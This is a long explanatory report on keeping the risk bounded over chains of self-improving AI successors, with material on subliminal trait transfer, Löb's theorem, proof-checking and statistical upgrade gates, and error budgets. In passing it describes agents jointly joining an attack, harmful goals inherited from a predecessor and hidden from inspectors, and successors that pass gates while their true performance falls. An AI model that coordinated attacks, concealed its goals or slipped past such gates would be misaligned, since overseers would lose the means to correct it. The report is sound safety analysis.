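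Shared causes also change the kind of failure to expect in a delegation tree. If 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance that at least one does so is 70%. If all of that risk comes from one flaw that affects every agent or none, the chance falls to 0.1%, but any failure involves all 1,200 agents. A loss that requires hundreds of agents to act at once is practically impossible in the first case but has a 0.1% chance in the second. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined a single attack, so large groups of agents can act together in practice. A developer who relies on the low total risk from a shared cause should therefore check that the safeguards could withstand every agent failing at once.

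### What a record of clean steps proves

If a developer's first 100 AI successors caused no irreversible loss, the strength of that record as evidence of safety depends on what the developer believed before the chain began.

Suppose the risk p is the same at every step, but the developer has no idea what it is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A chain with risk p passes N steps with probability (1 − p)^N. Clean steps therefore make high values of p less believable, and after N of them the developer's estimate of the next step's risk is

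∫ p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession. The estimate starts at 1/2, falls to 1/12 after ten clean steps, and reaches 1/102 after 100.

These are the risks of the 1/(n + 1) schedule, so the developer should still expect the chain to fail eventually. After N clean steps, the chance of passing another M is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). A chain that has passed 100 steps therefore has a 50.2% chance of passing 100 more, and one that has passed 1,000 has a 50.02% chance of passing another 1,000. The developer would need 9,899 clean steps to bring the risk over the next 100 down to 1%.

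In this calculation, the risk p is fixed, so the chain gets no safer as it continues. Only the developer's estimate of p changes. Similarly, when an AI agent faces a mixture of easy and hard tasks, its hazard can appear to fall even though no single task has become safer.

Treating all values as equally likely is very pessimistic, because it gives the first step a 50% risk. A developer with good evidence from elsewhere might start with an average estimate of 0.1%. In one standard way of modeling this, the next step after N steps without a failure has a risk of 1/(N + 1,000). The total risk then passes 1% at the eleventh step and 50% at about the thousandth. The sum of these step risks is also infinite.

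The same thing happens with every prior (the developer's starting distribution over possible risks) unless it gives some probability to a risk of exactly zero. For any constant risk p above zero, the chance of surviving N steps, (1 − p)^N, approaches zero as N grows. Only chains with p = 0 survive forever, so the chance of surviving forever equals the prior probability that p is zero.

Suppose the developer gives this a 90% chance and spreads the other 10% evenly over all per-step failure rates from 0 to 1. The chance of passing N steps is then 0.9 + 0.1/(N + 1), so the total risk rises towards 10% as N grows. After N steps without a failure, the risk at the next step is 1/((N + 2)(9N + 10)), which falls roughly as 1/N² and so has a finite sum over all steps.

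| Clean steps so far | Risk of next step, all values equally likely | Risk of next step, 90% chance of zero risk | Chance of ever failing from here, 90% chance of zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.083% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.0011% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.000011% | 0.011% |

After ten clean steps, the developer in the last two columns has a 1% chance of ever failing. The chain as a whole still exceeds the 1% budget, because the first ten steps carried a 9.1% risk. To keep the total within 1%, the developer would have needed, before running the chain, to be 99% sure that the risk was zero.

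Such confidence in a risk of exactly zero is hard to justify, because computers can malfunction and people can make mistakes. For a finite chain, a very small risk works almost as well. If the developer replaces zero with one in a billion per step, a million steps add only about 0.1% to the total. The developer still needs to justify the 90% with something other than the clean record, such as a good argument that all the steps depend on the same well-tested component.

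The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant. If the developer has separate evidence that each step is safer than the last, lasting survival is possible even if the risk never reaches zero. But successors may also become more dangerous as they become more capable, and then a clean record from weaker models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. A participant in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* raised a related objection to statistical guarantees: if a test assumes that all cases come from the same conditions, every change of context breaks the guarantee. Another replied that some statistical tests don't need this assumption. Those tests still need some other link between the observed steps and future ones.

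A record may also look clean because nobody noticed the failure. The single inherited flaw from earlier had a 1% prior probability. If each inspection has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, ten clean inspections reduce that probability to 0.35%, and fifty reduce it to 0.005%. If inspections can never reveal the flaw, the probability stays at 1% however many the chain passes. Repeating the same inspection is closer to the second case, since a flaw that escaped it once will probably escape it again for the same reason.

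### How related models come to share traits

The owl experiment by Vo and colleagues followed earlier work on the same effect, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed the teacher to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it generated number sequences or other unrelated output. Some students trained on that output named cats as their favourite animal and expressed enthusiasm beyond the one-word answer.

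Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the owl experiment. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later found it in another small model, Gemma-3-4B-it, so the effect does not depend on one company's models.

Researchers still dispute how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper training method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, whether a successor inherits a hidden trait may depend on the training method, and a developer could reduce the danger by training all the weights. The results on OpenAI's models are harder to interpret because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.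 The paper therefore focuses on models with public weights, and a developer that uses a different training method would have to repeat the experiment on its own models.

How fast an inherited trait fades matters as much as whether it is passed on. In the owl experiment, the share of answers mentioning owls was 55.6% in the first students and fell by about 10% per generation on average. Suppose a flaw faded at the same rate, and a model's chance of causing an irreversible loss were proportional to the flaw's strength, reaching 0.1% at full strength. The students' risks would then add up to about 0.54%, even in an endless chain. But if the flaw stopped fading at 20% of full strength, every later generation would add 0.02%, and the total risk in an endless chain would be 100%. The experiment was too short to tell these two cases apart.

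### Testing for a common cause

A developer can look for shared causes in faults that people found and repaired, because these leave a record and irreversible failures may not. The useful measurement is how often a model and its immediate successor have the same fault.

Suppose 1% of all models have a certain fault. If the faults arise independently, a model and its successor should both have it in about one pair in 10,000. Now suppose instead that a faulty model's successor inherits the fault 99% of the time, while a clean model's successor develops it only once in 10,000 times. Over a long record, about 1% of models will still have the fault, but both models will have it in about 98 pairs in 10,000.

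Starting from a clean model, the chance that the fault appears at least once in 100 steps is about 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. The fact that 1% of models have the fault is not enough to tell which case applies. A developer who counted each inherited copy as a new failure would greatly overestimate how often new failures begin.

A successor may share a fault with its predecessor because it inherited the fault, because both models learned it from the same training data, or because the same faulty test flagged them both. To find the source, the developer can rebuild some successors with one thing changed, such as the starting model, the data or the training method. If the matching faults disappear only when the starting model changes, the successors probably inherited them from that model. If they disappear when the data changes, the data is a common cause that could also affect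 a reviewer trained on it.

This comparison only works if the sample contains enough faults. With 1,000 pairs instead of 10,000, the developer would expect 0.1 matching pairs if faults were independent and about ten if they were inherited, which is still a clear difference. If only one model in 100,000 had the fault, 1,000 pairs would probably contain no examples. The developer would also have to argue that repairable faults spread the same way as harmful goals. A model that writes faulty code has no reason to hide the fault from its inspectors, but a model with harmful goals might.

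## Requiring a proof before each successor is approved

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky preferred proofs to test scores because if a proof's axioms (the statements it takes for granted) are true, everything that follows from them is true. The thousandth proof therefore adds no risk beyond that of the first. He suggested proofs only for certain kinds of change at some stages of development, and he expected those changes to take place inside a computer chip, which behaves much more predictably than the outside world.

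Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and in language models justifies reconsidering self-modifying programs. If every modification must come with a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing.

### What a proof leaves to chance

A chain that relies on proofs can still fail in several ways:

- The axioms may be false. If they contradict each other, every statement follows from them, including the safety of any successor.
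- The specification, which defines "safe" in formal terms, may leave out something that matters. A successor that provably never deletes its overseers' files might still deceive them.
- The program that checks the proofs may have a fault, and an AI that searches for any proof the checker will pass may find it.
- The hardware may fail, so that a machine reports an invalid proof as valid.

If every step uses the same axioms, specification and checker, a fault in any of them could affect every step, so its probability counts only once toward the total risk. A developer who is 99.5% sure that the specification has no gap can put the total risk from gaps at no more than 0.5%, however many successors follow. But if each successor has new abilities and needs a new specification, each specification adds another chance of a gap.

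Hardware can fail at every step, but adding checks as the chain grows can keep the total risk bounded. Suppose a machine accepts an invalid proof once in a million checks, and different machines err independently. The developer could use one machine for the first thousand steps, two up to the millionth step, three up to the billionth and so on, accepting a proof only if all the machines agree. Even if every proof were invalid, the total risk over an endless chain would be about 0.1%. Adding 0.2% for false axioms, 0.5% for gaps in the specification and 0.1% for a faulty checker gives 0.9%, just within the developer's 1% risk budget. The hardware figure is the easiest of these to defend because engineers can measure how often machines fail, but they have no comparable way to measure gaps in a specification.

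### The Löbian obstacle

A successor chain also needs each agent to approve a successor that will itself act on proofs. Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of deduction, and takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent might reason as follows:

1. My successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
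2. So if it takes action a, then □(a is safe).
3. So a is safe.

The last step needs T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every statement φ about the safety of an action. Löb's theorem rules this out for any useful T, because it states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. If T proved □φ → φ for every statement φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

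The proof of Löb's theorem uses three properties of T, which ordinary arithmetic has:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to □L → φ. Mathematicians can construct such a sentence in any theory that can describe its own proofs. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then reason as follows:

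1. L implies □L → φ, by the definition of L.
2. So □L implies □(□L → φ), by the first and third properties, and therefore □□L → □φ, by the third again.
3. □L also implies □□L, by the second property, so □L implies □φ.
4. By the assumption, □φ implies φ, so □L implies φ.
5. That is exactly what L states, so T has proved L.
6. By the first property T proves □L, and with line 4 it proves φ.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid this.

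An agent can get around the obstacle by checking each of its successor's proofs itself. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes this option, in which the second agent takes no actions and only proves theorems for the first. Delegation is much more demanding, because the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a related requirement the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. Otherwise the successor could hardly be more intelligent than its builder. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem of reasoning reliably about a more capable future self.

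### A chain that runs out

A theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. That last agent cannot approve a successor, so the chain ends after three handovers.

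The developer could allow more handovers by starting with a higher-numbered theory. An agent using T₁₀₀ allows 100 handovers, and a million would need T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. In a delegation tree, the number needed depends only on the depth, since all the delegates of one agent can use the same theory. But no starting point allows an endless chain. Even a theory that combines all the numbered ones can approve only a successor with some particular number, and that number limits the remaining handovers.

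Each later agent can also prove less mathematics than its predecessor, although a successor is supposed to be more capable. For example, T₀ can prove that each particular Goodstein sequence, a sequence of numbers that grows enormously before it falls, eventually reaches zero. It cannot prove the general statement that all of them do, but a theory that proves a suitably strong statement of T₀'s soundness can.

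### The constructions of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can prove that it is right to activate the next, and no agent's mathematical power falls below a fixed level.

One of them reverses the direction of trust, so that each theory assumes that whatever the next one up proves is true. The simplest version fails because the theories differ only in their numbering. Raising every number by one turns any proof in the lowest theory into a proof in the theory above, whose proofs the lowest theory assumes are correct. The lowest theory therefore also proves that its own proofs are correct, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

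To block this, they made the trust at level n conditional on the number n not encoding a proof of a contradiction in a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. A computer can check this condition for any particular n, so each agent can use it. But no agent can prove that it holds for every n, because that would prove set theory consistent, and the agents' theories are too weak for that. The agents therefore cannot shift all their proofs upward. However, the lowest theory can now prove that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that set theory contains a contradiction. Almost all mathematicians think set theory is consistent. If they are right, the agents' axioms are not all true, and the developer has lost the original reason for using proofs.

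In the other construction, all the agents use the same theory, which contains an unspecified whole number κ. When a successor proves something, its predecessor may accept the result with κ replaced by κ − 1, if κ is above zero. Someone outside the system can see that κ can be arbitrarily large, so the guarantee covers any number of steps. This avoids the false claim about set theory, but it is unclear what κ should mean to the agent, or why it should assume that κ is above zero.

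Neither construction is close to a design for a real AI. They apply to agents that reason with certainty, and the draft extends them to environments that are deterministic but partly unknown. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered only what they called a very crude extension to agents that weigh probabilities, and they left open how an agent with limited computing power should decide whether to modify itself.

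Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A developer could, for example, fix the goals and the proof checker and allow changes only elsewhere. This makes the proofs easier, but the developer would have to show that the changeable parts cannot get around the fixed ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That avoids the obstacle but brings back the original problem, because the approximation errors must have a finite sum over an unlimited chain.

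### Agents that reason with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose a system assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90%. It can then prove "if the system gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the condition is never met. If Löb's theorem held for such systems, they would also prove 0 = 1, but they don't. The usual proof of the theorem fails because it requires the system to determine its own probabilities exactly, and the system can only do so to within an arbitrarily small, nonzero margin.

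This removes an obstacle but doesn't supply a working agent. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post on a theory of this kind, warned that the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until someone had found a version that a computer could run and worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of outcomes. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. They studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

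The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. The result assumes that the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same outward behaviour without it, and the two are equally good. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled every future action has nobody to trust. Such an agent also cannot satisfy the Vingean principle.

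They therefore turned to an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent may have trouble coordinating with itself. In their example, it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses green the other time is less than one in three, red has the higher expected payoff. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a theorem has to exclude these cases.

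Their main theorem shows that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, under five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further self-modifications.
- Making the modification is worth the same as appearing to make it and later taking the action it would have forced.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best action it could name now.
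- The best action in one situation stays the best when the agent also chooses well in the other.
- The agent knows the rule by which it makes decisions, though not which actions the rule will select.

Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification severe and expect that future work can relax them. They suspect that some limit will always remain, because an agent can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change and so cannot learn from them how good the change is. They compare the assumption about later choices to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. For a successor chain, the most serious limit is the ban on modifications that force further modifications, since the systems in the chain go on to change or replace themselves.

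Even without these restrictions, the theorem would not give the developer a step risk. It concerns what the agent prefers according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent with harmful goals could satisfy every assumption and preserve those goals. The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent, so it might still modify itself for no reason. At best, a result of this kind would help show that an agent keeps its good goals, once the developer has established that it has them.

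### What an automatic gate cannot guarantee

Besides trust between agents, there must be a gate that judges each proposal. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what a fully automatic gate can guarantee. They treat each agent as a program with a true score, which may depend on everything the program would ever do. The gate must always stop and either approve or reject the program. It is sound if it never approves a program that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is.

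No gate can approve every real improvement and nothing else for all possible programs. To prove this, suppose the current program scores 0, and a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1. A proposed successor could contain a copy of the gate and run it on the successor's own code. If the gate approves, the successor outputs 0, so the approval was wrong. If the gate rejects, the successor outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, guarantees that programs can refer to their own code in this way.

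Asking the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals doesn't help, because the system that writes the list can use the same trick. Randomness doesn't help either. If a randomized gate made each kind of error at most a third of the time on every proposal, simulating it over all its coin flips would give an exact gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to construct a proposal that defeats it, but such a proposal still exists, and a system that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person.

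The result still allows a safe gate. If the score measures safety, the gate needs to be sound, and a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful gate accepts only proposals that come with a valid proof of improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after it has found a proof that the change raises its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. One reason is that a proof of improvement may have to establish that the old program would run forever without succeeding, and no sound proof system can do this in every case. A missed improvement only delays the chain, but a developer whose gate rejects most useful successors will be tempted to loosen it.

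These are also worst-case results about all possible proposals. The false acceptance rate in the developer's calculation is an average over the proposals the gate actually receives, so the theorems don't rule out a very low rate.

### Limits that restore a guarantee

Moser and colleagues recover weaker forms of both guarantees by setting three limits in advance: how long the gate runs each program, how many proposals it evaluates, and how long it waits for each proposal. The gate can then run every candidate up to the time limit and pick one that scores better within that time. The trick with the copied gate no longer works, because the gate takes longer to run than the time limit for candidates.

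For agents that act in an environment, the guarantee also requires that the possible actions and observations are finite in number, that the gate can calculate the probabilities and rewards exactly, and that the agent's computing time per step is capped. These conditions might hold in a simulated game, but they do not hold on the internet.

The guarantee also covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain in which every approved successor raises that score while the true score falls. For example, the first program might solve all ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each successor then solves one more task within the time limit but can no longer solve another task at all.

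| Approved updates | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No program in this chain tries to deceive the gate. The gate doesn't check for the slow solutions, so a successor can lose them and still be approved. Harm that appears only after a safety test ends would go undetected in the same way, even with a correct proof that each successor passed the test.

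Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional check with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost solutions. This works for lost performance because the developer can restore an earlier version. But the longer check comes too late if a successor has already caused an irreversible loss, so a developer worried about that kind of failure would need to run it before adopting a successor. It is an open question how fast such losses can build up when the proposing system adapts to the schedule of checks.

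### Whether the idealised problem matters

Critics of this research doubt that it will ever apply to real systems. In the discussion of the 2013 draft, the commenter who had compared a self-improving AI to the Chinese economy argued that there were so many possible designs for AI that work on the draft's model would probably turn out to be irrelevant, unless that model was far more likely than, say, 10 billion others. He thought researchers could instead wait until the design of advanced AI became clearer.

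Others questioned whether Löb's theorem was the right thing to worry about. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound. Programmers also routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for all programs, and an AI could restrict itself to changes that are easy to verify. The defenders replied that human reasoning isn't reliable enough for a billion changes in a row. They added that a detailed check of the next program doesn't cover its distant descendants, whose designs nobody yet understands. For those, the developer needs a general argument that each system approves only safe successors, and the Löbian obstacle arises in making that argument.

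Yudkowsky accepted that the draft was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a practical chess computer, but someone who couldn't give it would be too confused about chess to build one. A precise model also lets people state exactly which problems it fails to solve. He admitted he couldn't be certain the comparison held.

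The comparison with chess is weakest on the specification. The rules of chess define a win exactly, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful goal that a checker could apply to a language model. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and no one has written down the conditions those numbers must satisfy for the model to be safe. Scrivens has tried a verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but this is far from proving anything about a system able to design its own successor.

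Developers have a better chance of proving facts about the ordinary software around a model. They might prove that no successor can write to the files that contain the gate. That would remove one route to failure at every later step, as long as the software and hardware stayed the same. The proof would not stop a successor from persuading an employee to change the files. Developers would also still have to judge the model itself with tests that an unsafe model could pass.

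## Setting a lifetime error budget for tests of successive upgrades

Any test can give a wrong result, and the chance of at least one wrong result grows with the length of the chain. Suppose a developer's test has a 5% chance of passing an upgrade that is no better than the current version. If the developer tests 40 such upgrades and the errors are independent, the chance of adopting at least one is 87%. The developer can instead fix one total chance of error for the whole chain and give each test a share of it.

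*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) builds a procedure on this idea. It requires good evidence that a change raises a declared score, such as the share of tasks solved, rather than the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The procedure limits the chance that this evidence ever misleads the developer.

### The procedure and the errors it prevents

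Each attempt to upgrade has five steps:

1. Generate candidate upgrades and, if useful, screen them on development data.
2. Choose one candidate and freeze it, along with the current version, the score, the way of sampling test tasks and the test itself.
3. Number the attempt and reserve an error allowance for it before seeing any results.
4. Compare the two versions on fresh tasks. Adopt the candidate if it passes, and otherwise keep the current version.
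5. Record the allowance as spent, whatever the outcome, and develop the next proposals from the version now in use.

Testing each chosen candidate on fresh tasks guards against accepting one that was only lucky in screening. Suppose 100 candidates can each solve half of all tasks, the same as the current version. The best of them will typically solve about 62 of 100 screening tasks, but only about 50 of 100 new ones. Reusing the same validation data at every step brings back the risk of accepting a lucky candidate. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that a better validation score is not enough if an agent can keep enlarging the range of models it chooses from. The paper's safeguard also caps the complexity of the models the agent can reach.

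Freezing prevents a developer from testing one thing and adopting another. A test of one trained model can show that the model is better, but not that its training recipe would produce a better model next time. To adopt the recipe, the developer has to compare scores from several fresh training runs.

Reserving the allowance in advance prevents the developer from choosing it to fit the result. If a candidate would pass only with a 2% allowance but the developer reserved 0.5%, the candidate fails.

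A failed test must still use up its share of the error budget, because otherwise the developer could repeat the test until the candidate passed. A useless candidate that takes 200 independent tests, each with a 0.5% chance of passing it, has a 63% chance of passing at least one. The same problem arises if the software crashes and restarts its count at attempt 1, or if the developer tests several candidates in one round and counts only one test against the budget.

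### Why the total error stays within the budget

Write α_k for the allowance at attempt k and δ for the total budget. The main theorem has two conditions:

- Whatever happened earlier, a candidate that is no better than the current version passes attempt k with probability at most α_k.
- The allowances add up to at most δ, however the chain develops.

The chance of ever adopting a candidate that is no better than the version it replaces is then at most δ.

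To prove this, let B_k be the event that candidate k is no better and the developer adopts it. Once the developer has frozen both versions, one of them is better or they are equal, even though the developer doesn't know which. If the candidate is better, B_k cannot happen. If it isn't, the first condition limits the chance of B_k to α_k. Averaging over all possible histories gives P(B_k) ≤ E[α_k], where E means the average. By the union bound,

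P(B_1 or B_2 or …) ≤ E[α_1] + E[α_2] + … = E[α_1 + α_2 + …] ≤ δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent. An earlier successor may have designed the candidate, and the developer may have chosen it because of earlier test results. Each test only has to be valid given that history.

If the score and the source of tasks never change, then with probability at least 1 − δ every adoption raises the true score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the developer will adopt anything, since a gate that rejects every candidate also satisfies it.

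### Dividing the budget among unlimited attempts

One schedule that Wu and colleagues suggest is

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k allowances add up to δ × k/(k + 1). With a 1% budget, the developer has used 0.5% after one attempt, 0.91% after ten and 0.99% after 100, and the total never reaches 1%.

Other schedules divide the budget differently. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses

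α_k = δ / [Z k log²(k + 1)],

where log is the natural logarithm and Z ≈ 3.39 makes the allowances add up to exactly δ. He warns that putting 2 in place of Z, which he calls the obvious choice, would spend about 1.69 times the budget. A developer who used it with a 1% budget could have a total error of 1.69% without noticing, because each separate allowance looks reasonable.

| Attempt | δ/[k(k + 1)] | Sengupta's schedule | Equal shares for 100 attempts |
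|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.61% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.0091% | 0.0051% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.000099% | 0.00014% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010% | 0.0000062% | nothing left |

Sengupta's schedule is stricter around the tenth attempt but about six times looser at the thousandth. If the developer can enforce a limit of 100 attempts, dividing the budget equally among them makes the later tests much easier to pass. Every test counts as an attempt, whether or not the candidate is adopted, so a developer who tests ten candidates for every one adopted reaches attempt 100 at about the tenth successor.

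### A test that the developer can check at any time

The developer would like to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but an ordinary significance test then no longer guarantees its error limit. Each look at the results is another chance for an upgrade to pass by luck, and a developer who keeps adding tasks will eventually pass an upgrade that makes no difference. An anytime-valid test keeps its error limit however often the developer looks.

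One such test works like a series of bets. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it that the candidate will do better on the next task. If only the candidate solves the task, the stake grows by half. If only the current version solves it, the stake halves in size. If both succeed or both fail, the stake stays the same. In general, the stake after n tasks is

E_n = (1 + λX_1)(1 + λX_2)…(1 + λX_n),

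where λ is the fraction bet, here 0.5, and X is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the average stake never rises above 1. Suppose the developer stops betting when the stake reaches 200. If the chance of reaching 200 were above 1/200, the average stake would exceed 1. So a candidate that is no better has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the test continues. This bound is a case of Ville's inequality, and it matches the 0.5% allowance for the first attempt. For attempt k, with allowance α_k, the stake must reach 1/α_k.

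The table follows an invented first attempt. It leaves out ties.

| Wins | Losses | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 3 | 54.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 207.8 |

The developer adopts the candidate after the twentieth win. At attempt 10 the same record would not be enough, because the stake would have to reach 11,000. With ten wins and ten losses, the stake would have shrunk to 0.06.

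The developer must fix the betting fraction before the test or choose it using only earlier results. The fraction doesn't affect the error limit, but it affects which improvements the test can detect. When the fraction is half, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks that are not ties. With a smaller fraction, the test can detect smaller improvements but takes longer. Wu and colleagues also describe splitting the initial stake among several fractions and adding up the results.

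### What happened in the experiments

Wu and colleagues first used a problem small enough that they could know the true effect of every change. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each curve into intervals, and its score was the share of areas it estimated to within a set tolerance. Each proposal changed the number of intervals. For each of two tolerances, they ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds under every policy, and they gave the Statistical Gödel Machine a lifetime error budget of 5%.

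The results below use a tolerance of 0.001. An error means adopting at least one change that did not improve the score.

| Policy | Trajectories with an error | Average final score | Average comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt after an eight-task screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm, allowing 5% error per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm, with a 5% lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
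| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation clearly helped. Under screening alone, every trajectory with an error included a change that made the program worse. But the lifetime budget had no advantage over a constant 5% allowance and required slightly more comparisons. At the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, no policy made an error, and screening alone reached the same final score as the lifetime budget, 61.0%, with less than a third as many comparisons.

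A second set of simulations mixed helpful, useless and harmful proposals. Across four settings, errors occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of trajectories under the lifetime budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the constant allowance. Almost all of the difference came from useless changes, and both policies very rarely adopted harmful ones. The lifetime budget also rejected more good changes. In one setting with small improvements, it adopted 0.32 good changes per trajectory on average, compared with 1.30 for the constant allowance.

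These results make the constant allowance look better than it would in an endless chain. Its error rate stayed low partly because the trajectories lasted only 40 rounds and the tests made fewer errors than allowed. *PACE* (2026) defends a constant allowance for each decision because a test that corrected for repeated decisions sometimes missed real improvements. It acknowledges that this allowance does not limit the chance of error over a whole run. If useless proposals keep arriving and each has at least some fixed chance of passing, the developer will eventually adopt one.

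Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real image classifier, using ImageNet photographs from 100 categories. From a 5% error budget, they allowed 2.5% for the first attempt and 0.83% for the second, and left the rest unused. For each attempt, they trained three versions with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a model. They then compared the best of the three with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. Because they fixed the number of draws in advance, they could use an ordinary significance test.

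In the first attempt, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current model on 954, so they adopted the candidate. They then trained a second candidate from it, which appeared to be 0.43 percentage points better on the development images. On the fresh draws, the second candidate had 401 wins and 405 losses against the first, so they kept the first. On 12,804 other images checked later, the rejected model was only 0.04 points better. The gate had worked as intended, but two attempts are far too few to measure its error rate.

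The revised paper also no longer counts some upgrades from earlier experiments as certified, because the published confidence bounds didn't support certifying them. A budget is of little use unless the developer can later show which test each upgrade passed and what evidence that test used.

### Gradual decline in medical software

Statisticians faced a similar problem in medicine before developers began testing self-improving agents. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved machine-learning software only in a fixed form, but in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers make updates under a procedure the agency had approved in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked what would happen if a manufacturer kept submitting updates indefinitely.

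One concern is bio-creep, a gradual decline through updates that each seem acceptable. Suppose a rule allows an update to diagnostic software to be slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another. One update loses 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and gains 1.25 points of specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The next gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Both updates pass, but the software is now 1.25 points worse on each measure.

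Feng and colleagues simulated 200 proposals of this kind. When each update had to be acceptable only relative to the latest approved version, sensitivity and specificity fell from about 79% to 72%. Both stayed at about 78% when each update had to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. In another simulation, in which proposals alternately improved and declined, comparing updates only with the original version let the software lose much of what it had gained.

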